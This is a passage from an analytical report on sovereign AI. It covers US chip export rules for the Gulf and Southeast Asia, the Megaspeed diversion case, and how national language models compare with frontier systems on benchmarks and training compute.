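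Critics worry most that China will get access to the chips. Smuggling a rack that weighs more than a tonne is difficult, and inspectors can count racks. Renting is harder to police because a company in Shanghai could use a GPU in Abu Dhabi remotely. Freifeld reports that the possibility of Chinese customers was one reason officials disagreed over G42's earlier licences. To prevent such rentals, the operator has to check who its customers are and who owns them. Outsiders cannot judge those checks while the detailed requirements remain unpublished.

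Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also objects to the Trump family's business ties. She says Sheikh Tahnoun, who is behind G42 and MGX, secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the family. MGX used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These ties make it harder to trust a process in which three officials of the same administration decide who joins the list, though they don't prove that money influenced the July rule, which also has military and commercial explanations.

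Surveillance is a more serious concern than the size of the campus suggests. Both governments have imprisoned people for what they wrote online, and a language model can read far more messages than human censors can. Processing 10,000 tokens a day from each of 10 million people would require about 1.2 million tokens a second, or about 240 GPUs at the 4,800 tokens a second that one B200 achieved with Soofi S. The Emirates could have done this under any of the export rules, so limiting the number of chips offers little protection. Restricting how the chips are used might protect people better, if someone could check compliance.

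The number of chips matters much more for training frontier models. The first stage of Stargate UAE, with roughly 70,000 GPUs, could in principle repeat the estimated training of Mistral's Large 4 in three and a half days. OpenAI would normally control what runs on the GPUs, but they are on Emirati land, and the government could seize them in a serious dispute. It would then lose American support and replacements, and would still need the people and data to train a competitive model. Stealing OpenAI's model weights from the site might be more tempting, since they would be useful immediately.

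The Gulf governments also give up some control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses a political scientist's distinction between four kinds of sovereignty, including recognition by other states, control over what crosses the border, and the exclusion of outsiders from authority within it. The July rule gives the Emirates recognition by moving them into a group of mostly American allies, but a US agency now decides which companies in Abu Dhabi may receive advanced chips freely. The paper compares the sale of sovereign AI to the oil concessions. Aramco is a hopeful precedent for the Gulf, since it began with a concession to an American company in 1933 and was wholly owned by the Saudi state by 1980. But Saudi Arabia had the oil, and the next generation of chips will again come from abroad.

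### Conditions on access, not on behaviour

The terms published for the Gulf are security conditions, which limit who may reach the chips, data or model weights. None is a safety condition, which would govern how a model behaves or how its developer tests for dangers and reports them. The July rule restricts recipients and keeps existing bans on certain uses, such as weapons programmes. It does not require G42 to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it, or to report an accident during training. The November 2025 approvals mention reporting, but in a statement about securing chips. The withdrawn January 2025 rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it too regulated who could receive them.

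Unpublished agreements may go further. OpenAI's policies apply to its models wherever they run, but would not apply to a model that G42 or Humain trained for itself. When G42's exemption expires in April 2027, BIS could make safety testing a condition of renewal.

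## Southeast Asia and the US export rule of November 2026

Nvidia needed a licence to ship its best chips to the Gulf, but for years it could sell them to most of Southeast Asia without one. Developers built data centres across the region, especially in the Malaysian state of Johor, and some rented capacity to Chinese companies that could not legally buy the same chips. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule to stop these rentals. The rule also applies to the region's national AI projects, whether or not they have Chinese customers.

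### Nvidia's partners in the region

| Country | Partner | Computers | Models | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | YTL, a private conglomerate | Blackwell racks at its campus in Johor, under a $4.3 billion plan from December 2023 | ILMU, for Malay | political support |
| Indonesia | Indosat, a telecoms company | a cloud of Hopper chips, run by its subsidiary Lintasarta | Sahabat-AI, with the technology company GoTo | runs a joint AI centre with Indosat, Nvidia and Cisco |
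| Vietnam | FPT, a technology company | a $200 million AI factory with Hopper chips | models for business customers | signed an agreement with Nvidia in December 2024 on a research centre and a data centre |
| Vietnam | Viettel, a telecoms company | the existing site from which the new data centre was to grow | Vietnamese language models | owns Viettel through the defence ministry |
| Singapore | AI Singapore, a research programme | mostly rented GPUs | SEA-LION, for the region's main languages | funds the programme |

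AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It built later versions on foreign models, first Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and then, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Indosat and GoTo built their first Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION's versions of Llama and Gemma, using Nvidia's NeMo software to continue the pretraining on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese text. An Indonesian bank that runs one of these models therefore relies on a Californian base model that was adapted first in Singapore and then in Indonesia. South Korea's contest would have disqualified such a model because it was built on a foreign one.

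As in Japan, this work needs few chips. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites figures from Malaysia's trade minister that put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. Nearly all of that is for commercial customers.

### Megaspeed and the fear of diversion

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and rented out their computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Such rentals were widely understood to be legal. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

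Sending the chips themselves to China without a licence is illegal, and US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing so. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarises a chronology published by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it identified possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore is also investigating.

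On 24 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" that the three listed under Malaysia were involved in diverting advanced hardware. Such an administrative judgement requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. In its statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. It is still unclear whether Nvidia contacted the investigators or whether anyone halted the inquiry, and Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked for records on both.

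### What the rule requires

BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported. It took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which means that the public can comment only after it is in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, adds two licence requirements:

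| | Chips for five countries | Remote use |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | data centres anywhere in the world |
| What needs a licence | sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one | supplying advanced chips to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |
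| Threshold | none for the size of the data centre | 12 million units of total processing performance |
| Exemption | companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, if the supplier files reports | commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| Deadline | in force since 19 November 2026 | 90 days for existing services, until 17 February 2027 |

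The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Vietnam is not among the five, but a 2023 US rule had already put it and the Gulf states under a licence requirement.

A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for 36,000 units:

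12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 GPUs

The limit of 333 B200s is equivalent to about 760 H100s and requires roughly one megawatt of data-centre power. At the average speed of the Soofi run, these chips could repeat the training of Soofi S in about a month, but they would need two years to train Mistral's Large 4. Chinese companies that stay under the threshold therefore have enough computing power to train small models and run them for a modest number of users, but far too little to train a frontier model.

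A Chinese company could try to rent 300 GPUs at each of ten sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to "linked" data centres as a group, meaning those that share resources and balance work between them. Training one large model across ten sites would require such links. The company could still run a separate copy of a finished model at each of ten unlinked sites to answer users' questions, and this seems to be the largest gap in the rule.

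The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the intended use, and it must investigate who owns its customers, directly or indirectly. The requirement also applies to later changes. If an operator in Johor buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a company in Shenzhen above the limit, the operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company with large Chinese customers in Malaysia also needs a licence.

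The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications under the remote-use requirement case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has applied the same standard since January 2026 to sales of certain chips to China itself, which BIS previously presumed it would refuse. A Chinese company that loses its rented GPUs in Johor may therefore be able to buy some chips outright, though not the best ones.

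The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's unenforced country caps, along with the controls on model weights.

BIS normally drafts such rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking to the Wall Street Journal, inferred that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said publicly that Commerce had stood in the way of action on Megaspeed. If Commerce dislikes the rule, it could grant licences more generously than the text suggests.

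### A Malaysian data centre under the rule

A hypothetical Malaysian company plans a site with 4,000 B200 GPUs. It will provide 1,000 free for a national language model, universities and ministries, and rent the other 3,000 to Chinese companies at $4 an hour per GPU to cover the cost of the whole site. If it borrows $60,000 per GPU, as Mistral did, and repays the loan over four years at 8% interest, it owes about $72 million a year. Electricity and staff might add $15 million, for a total of $87 million.

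| GPUs rented out | Price per hour | Income per year | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to Chinese companies, as planned | $4 | $105 million | +$18 million |
| 333 to Chinese companies, the rest idle | $4 | $12 million | −$75 million |
| 3,000, nearly all to other customers | $3 | $79 million | −$8 million |

The planned Chinese business is nine times the threshold. If BIS refuses a licence, the company has to find other customers for almost all of it while its neighbours in Johor do the same. The last row assumes that this competition brings the price down to $3. The company would then have to rent out about 3,300 GPUs to break even, which leaves 700 for national use. The price may hold while chips are scarce, but a bank has to consider that it might not.

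The rule would still apply if the company gave up every Chinese customer, because its headquarters are in Malaysia. Its supplier needs a licence for the chips and will need another when the company replaces them. The company could avoid this by leasing its buildings to an American cloud company, which can bring in chips under the exemption. The site would then not need a licence and would probably be profitable, but Malaysia would no longer own the computers, and the universities and ministries would be customers of an American company.

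The company could also look for Chinese customers that use the GPUs only to recommend products or videos. Malaysia already hosts computing for social media and e-commerce. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator would have to monitor what its customers run. EconoTimes reports that the exemption comes with conditions on reporting and due diligence.

### The cost so far

By early December, three weeks after the announcement, several people had estimated how much business the region might lose. The estimates measure different things:

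| Source | Estimate | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Banking executives, 13 November | lenders had stopped about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres | the smuggling investigation and fear of new controls |
| A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, based in Shanghai | up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" | the November rule |
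| Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm | about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity could be affected | a separate American plan to keep data centres at home |

The bankers' estimate comes from Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, and predates the rule by three days. The Shanghai manager, whom Mustaffa does not name, said operators had signed for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity was speculative, and operators might never have built it. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports Kenanga's estimate. None of the three is a count of cancelled contracts. The bankers' estimate is the most solid because it describes decisions lenders had already made.

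Investors reacted at once, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data-centre stock, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but had become more selective, and that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding.

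On 20 November Trump said his administration would impose "tremendous penalties" on companies that put data centres in other countries, but gave no details. Kenanga's estimate concerns this plan, which could harm Malaysia more than the export rule does. The rule favours American tenants, so Malaysian operators would obviously respond by replacing Chinese customers with American ones. If the plan goes ahead, some of those American customers may stay at home too. Kenanga thinks a complete withdrawal is unlikely, because services need to be near their users and the United States is short of electricity.

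### How the governments responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should follow the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After Megaspeed was blacklisted, operators were told at his ministry's direction not to host or serve any of the seven entities. Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. It approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, and BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). China called the controls "economic coercion".

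Huang had lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose, arguing that competition from American companies abroad would hold back Chinese rivals. The November rule tests that argument, because a Malaysian company that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips has a reason to consider Huawei's, though buying them would risk angering Washington.

Nvidia's message in December 2026 was still "own your own intelligence". A company in Johor can own its model, data and GPUs, but it needs permission from the US government to rent more than about a megawatt of computing power to Chinese companies, and its supplier needs a licence to deliver the next generation of chips.

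Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the restrictions "quite worrying" on 6 December but said the situation was under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He asked two ministers to find out how the restrictions affect chipmakers, since tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake. Malaysia packages and tests chips for much of the world, and the rule also tightens the checks that packaging companies must make on chip designers. Anwar said Malaysia was still negotiating and he was working with Singapore and other governments in the region on a common position. The governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

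## How far national models trail frontier systems

Export rules and money largely determine which countries can train their own models. Whether a ministry or company should use those models depends on how far the models trail the best foreign ones. Researchers measure the gap by differences in test scores, months of delay and ratios of training compute, and the same model can look much further behind on one measure than on another.

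### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to measure the gap is to compare two models' scores on the same test. This understates the gap if the weaker model's developer trained it on the test questions, as the Soofi team accidentally did with GPQA. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on the eight with private ones. Training on the public questions probably explains part of this difference, although the private benchmarks may also test harder skills.

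Comparing a base model with a finished product overstates the gap, because leading products have had extensive post-training and many reason at length before they answer. Soofi S's published scores are for the base model, so they can be fairly compared only with the scores of other base models.

Months of delay are easier to interpret. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights were released to the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. He uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the delay was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's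 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

The delay excludes models that laboratories have not released, as Raschka notes, and it varies with the task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that China's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity and trailed closed models by six to seven months. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its general index since January 2026. But Anthropic's Fable models gained 8 points in about ten weeks. Version 5.1 scored 166 and version 5.2 scored 174, according to two issues of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The same difference in points can therefore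 mean quite different delays.

Leading developers keep their training compute secret, so a compute ratio requires an estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski describe 100,000 GPUs as the usual size of a frontier cluster in 2026. If such a cluster trained one model for 100 days at the average speed of the Soofi run, the compute would be:

100,000 GPUs × (8.6 × 10^6 seconds) × (5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP

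This is about 40 times the estimate for Mistral's Large 4 and 950 times the figure for Soofi S.

Ratios like these are misleading when the models come from different years, because training becomes more efficient. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B took seven times as much compute as Soofi S, but it came out in September 2023, and the Soofi run ended 32 months later. At that rate, the compute needed would have halved four times in between, so matching Soofi S's 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP run in 2023 would have taken about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what Falcon took.

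### National models beside the best public ones

The table leaves out adaptations of foreign models, such as Singapore's SEA-LION. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (Seo, 2026) gives the sizes of the South Korean models, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The October scores come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). All scores are from Artificial Analysis and use its Intelligence Index unless the table names the Progress Index.

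| Model | Country | Parameters (active) | Training compute (FLOP) | Independent score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | Germany | 32 billion (3.2 billion) | 5.1 × 10^23 | no figure |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1 trillion (49 billion) | about 1.2 × 10^25 | no figure |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | Japan | 8 billion (all) | 5.6 × 10^23 | no figure |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 106 billion (10 billion) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 18 (April) |
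| Motif 3 | South Korea | 314 billion (13 billion) | no figure | 47 (August) |
| Solar Open2 | South Korea | 250 billion (15 billion) | no figure | 37 (August) |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 688 billion (33 billion) | no figure | 35 (August) |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 750 billion (37 billion) | no figure | 31 (August) |
| Falcon 180B | UAE | 180 billion (all) | 3.8 × 10^24 | no figure |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | 34 billion | no figure | no figure |
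| Ergo | United States | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | no figure | 323 on the Progress Index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 3 trillion | no figure | 55 (October); 337 on the Progress Index |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | secret | secret | 53 (October) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | secret | secret | 58 (October) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | secret | secret | 368 on the Progress Index |

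Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index in early September, as Jang (2026) reports in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*. Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable, so Motif's 47 in August and Kimi's 55 in October do not establish an 8-point gap. The South Korean official who compared Motif's 47 with 60 for China and 63 for the United States was probably using the older version.

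By a rough estimate, Sarvam 105B was at least eight months behind frontier models in April 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 18 points that month, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was not a frontier model even when it came out eight months earlier, scored 33.

The index also leaves out skill in local languages, which most national developers say is what they do best. The August version combined nine tests of skills such as office work, coding, physics and reading long documents, according to iNews24, but none of them tests Korean.

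### Tests in the national language

South Korea offers the most evidence on local language, law and culture. Its developers report two wins over foreign models:

- KT, a telecoms company, had the best scores on Korean society and culture in a comparison that included Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026).
- Upstage's model had the highest Korean average in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

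The wins are narrower than they sound. KT wrote some of its tests itself. Upstage ran its own comparison, and the only closed models in it were small, fast ones. SK Telecom reports only that A.X K2 consistently improved on the company's previous model in a Korean test the company wrote. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom used that test to find the model's weaknesses, changed the training data to address them and tested again, so the final score partly measures how well the company prepared the model for the test.

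In *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, Seo (2026) describes a broader comparison that researchers at Seoul National University ran with 9,396 questions. A foreign model came first in every area. The last column compares how often the two models were wrong.

| Area, in Korean | Best foreign model | Best Korean model | Korean errors per foreign error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7: 99.1% | Kanana-2 (Kakao): 95.4% | 5.2 |
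| Harder science | GPT-5.5: 97.8% | Kanana-2: 88.5% | 5.1 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5: 96.3% | A.X 4.0 Light (SK Telecom): 82.2% | 4.8 |
| Common sense and context | Claude Opus 4.7: 93.4% | EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG): 69.8% | 4.6 |
| Literature | Claude Opus 4.7: 98.8% | Mi:dm 2.0 Base (KT): 86.7% | 10.8 |
| Following instructions | Gemma 4 31B (Google): 85.0% | Kanana-2: 76.6% | 1.6 |
| Understanding emotions | Claude Opus 4.7: 79.2 points | EXAONE 4.0 32B: 61.1 points | not applicable |

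The error ratios for common sense and basic science are about the same, although the gap in points is six times as large in common sense. Literature has the worst ratio, even though a national model might be expected to have an advantage there. The study did not include the newer and much larger models from the state contest, so it probably overstates how far behind South Korea's best models were in October.

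*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply Korean knowledge as well as recall it. The team started with questions about culture, professional licences and technical qualifications that at least two of three Korean models had got wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote new questions that required the same knowledge but more judgement. The team discarded those that a small OpenAI model could answer, and human annotators checked the rest. Of the final 287 questions, 78 require the model to decide whether a case meets the condition of a single rule, and 209 involve two or more competing rules. For example, Korean law lets a minor cancel a contract signed without a parent's consent, but not if the minor tricked the other party into believing he was an adult.

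| Model | One rule (% correct) | Competing rules (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 50.0 | 45.5 |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 56.4 | 37.3 |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | 41.0 | 28.2 |
| GLM-4.7 (China) | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (China) | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 92.3 |

The selection of questions puts the Korean models at a clear disadvantage. The same three models answered about 74% of the 7,340 existing questions the team started from correctly. They were also the first-round contest models from January, released months before Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. An unselected set of questions would show a smaller gap, but the set would have to be very different to reverse the order.

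The types of mistakes the models make are more informative than their ranking. Kim and colleagues compared questions that required the same knowledge but increasing amounts of judgement. Misapplying knowledge, rather than lacking it, accounted for 37% of the Korean models' mistakes on the easiest questions and 77% on the hardest. When the team supplied the relevant facts, every model except an older multilingual one answered at least 83% of the one-rule questions correctly, but many errors remained on questions where rules competed. More Korean text would help a model learn the rules, but choosing between them depends more on general reasoning, on which frontier developers spend far more.

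Results elsewhere are similar. Google's Gemma 4 beat Sarvam 105B on facts about India, and Soofi S only tied with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on questions about Germany. National models do best at producing text in local languages; Sarvam, for example, has a large lead on one translation benchmark. They also do best against foreign models that are older or similar in size.

### Losing access to the stronger model

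A government may still want the weaker model because it might lose access to the stronger one, or never get it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model with such strong hacking abilities. A ministry outside that group had to defend its systems without the model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that the preview had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

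Such a ministry had to wait about seven months for a comparable model it could download. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks. The earlier Kimi K3 had been much weaker in July. In a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times.

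The US government's order of June 2026 was more alarming because it affected models already in use. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even someone working in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including customers who used them through large cloud platforms. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Fable returned to foreign users on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the department had published no criteria that would have let an ally predict the decision.

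Frontier AI has been compared with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments were American allies, but they paid for their own system, Galileo, because they could not fully rely on American assurances.

The comparison supports having a second system, but not necessarily using it every day. Suppose a ministry's staff complete 100 tasks a day with a frontier model, 80 with a domestic one and 50 without AI. During a 13-working-day cut-off like June's, having a domestic model ready to take over would let them complete 390 more tasks. But if they used the domestic model all year, they would complete 20 fewer tasks on each of the other 237 working days, a loss of about 4,700. With these invented numbers, the domestic model is worth having only as a reserve. Everyday use needs another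 justification, such as confidential data that the ministry may not send abroad.

A reserve model would be adequate for much of cyber-defence. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting through system logs, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code do not require a frontier model. They call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

### Adapting an open-weight model instead

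A country can build its reserve model by adapting an existing one. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The team had at most 368 B200 GPUs at any time, and the final three-week run cost less than $450,000. The whole programme, including staff, experiments and reusable tools, cost about $40 million.

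The adapted model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, closing about 85% of the gap with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 79.5. But the company chose the tests, and nearly half of them cover law and tax, its main business. About a third of the gain came from a single test of political neutrality, on which the model's score rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Without that test, adaptation would have closed about two thirds of the gap. In coding, the model's score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, while Opus 4.8 scored 57.4. By late 2026, Opus 4.8 was itself no longer at the frontier.

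Even with these corrections, the result favours adaptation. KLEAR adds independent evidence, since Qwen3.5 beat all three Korean models in Korean without any special adaptation. A government could start from an even stronger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its 3 trillion parameters would need about three servers with eight B200s each. If the gain in political neutrality holds up in outside tests, it also matters for governments that worry about a Chinese model's views. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the data Alibaba used to train the original model.

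Open-weight models carry political risk. China could stop its companies from publishing the next generation, and in July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral and others responded with a public statement defending open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights and the machines to run them, rather than count on downloading them later.

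A stored copy of a foreign model would protect a government from a cut-off of a few weeks or months. After several years without new releases, the copy would be far behind the frontier, and the country would need engineers who can train a base model, as India has at Sarvam. Those engineers can stay in practice by training small models. The final training runs of Soofi S and Thomson together cost about $1.5 million, so a government could afford to keep an adapted foreign model in reserve and also train a small model from scratch.

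## Whether national data centres spread the capacity to train frontier models

Training a small national model takes a few hundred GPUs and a few weeks, while a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs working on a single job. Nvidia's programme brings large numbers of GPUs to countries that had few, so it could increase the number of states able to train the most capable and most dangerous models. Whether it does depends on where the chips are, how operators connect them and who uses them.

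### Where the computing power is

The usual estimate is that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. Epoch AI calculated these shares for May 2025 from a database of over 500 clusters. Its researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used GPT-4o to pick out the machines mentioned in the results, then looked up each machine's chips, owner and location by hand. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the database covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025, though it believes the distribution is broadly representative.

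Other publications repeat these figures, but their agreement is weak evidence that the shares are right, because they may all rely on Epoch AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI when it puts 90% of frontier computing power in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite that report for the same 90%. An Associated Press report that ABC News published in October 2026 gives the United States 75% and Europe about 5%, but names no source. Its American figure may be Epoch AI's, which was 17 months old by then.

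Epoch AI has since replaced the database with one that uses satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated while governments were announcing sovereign projects. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

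*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is a census of the regions where large cloud companies rent out GPUs. They called countries with chips suited to training "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running models "Compute South", and those with neither "Compute Desert". In a later study, they checked the customer websites of nine cloud providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI hubs in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the total as 32 countries.

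| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | about 75% | 15% | about 5% |
| Public cloud hubs on its territory | 26 of 132 | 22 | 27 (EU only) |
| Public cloud hubs its companies run, worldwide | 87 of 132 | 39 | 6 |

The Oxford method counts a small hub the same as a huge one, so the EU has one more hub than the United States despite having a small fraction of its computing power. The method also leaves out machines that companies keep for their own use, which include many of the largest training clusters. It is better at showing where a start-up can rent GPUs under local law than where anyone could train a frontier model.

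CNAS keeps an index of government projects that have received material public investment since 2023, excluding the United States and China. By June 2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries, 59% of them for infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed investment, but the totals combine money already spent with money that governments have only announced.

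### What Nvidia's 92% measures

In August 2026 the market research firm Counterpoint published a study of more than 80 countries outside the United States and China. It found domestic language models in about 55 of them and concluded that 92% of those models use Nvidia's chips (Einstein (2026), in *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index*). Benzinga's *Nvidia’s Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026), published the same day, used Counterpoint's figure to claim in its headline that Nvidia "already controls 92%" of the sovereign-AI market.

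Counterpoint was therefore counting models, although the headline reads like a share of chips or spending. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) covers both models trained from scratch and adaptations of foreign models. If the 92% includes both, a model that a university adapted on eight GPUs counts as much as one that a telecoms company trained on a thousand. Counterpoint has not published the full report, so the count is hard to check.

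CNAS gives a much lower figure, with Nvidia supplying the GPUs for 45% of infrastructure projects. This is probably an underestimate, because some entries in the index, such as a planned Spanish centre for health AI, do not name a chip supplier. Both counts show that governments depend heavily on Nvidia, but they do not measure those governments' capacity to train models.

### How long a frontier run would take

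The time a training run takes is:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A B200 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and 35% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. For 10,000 B200s this gives:

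5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

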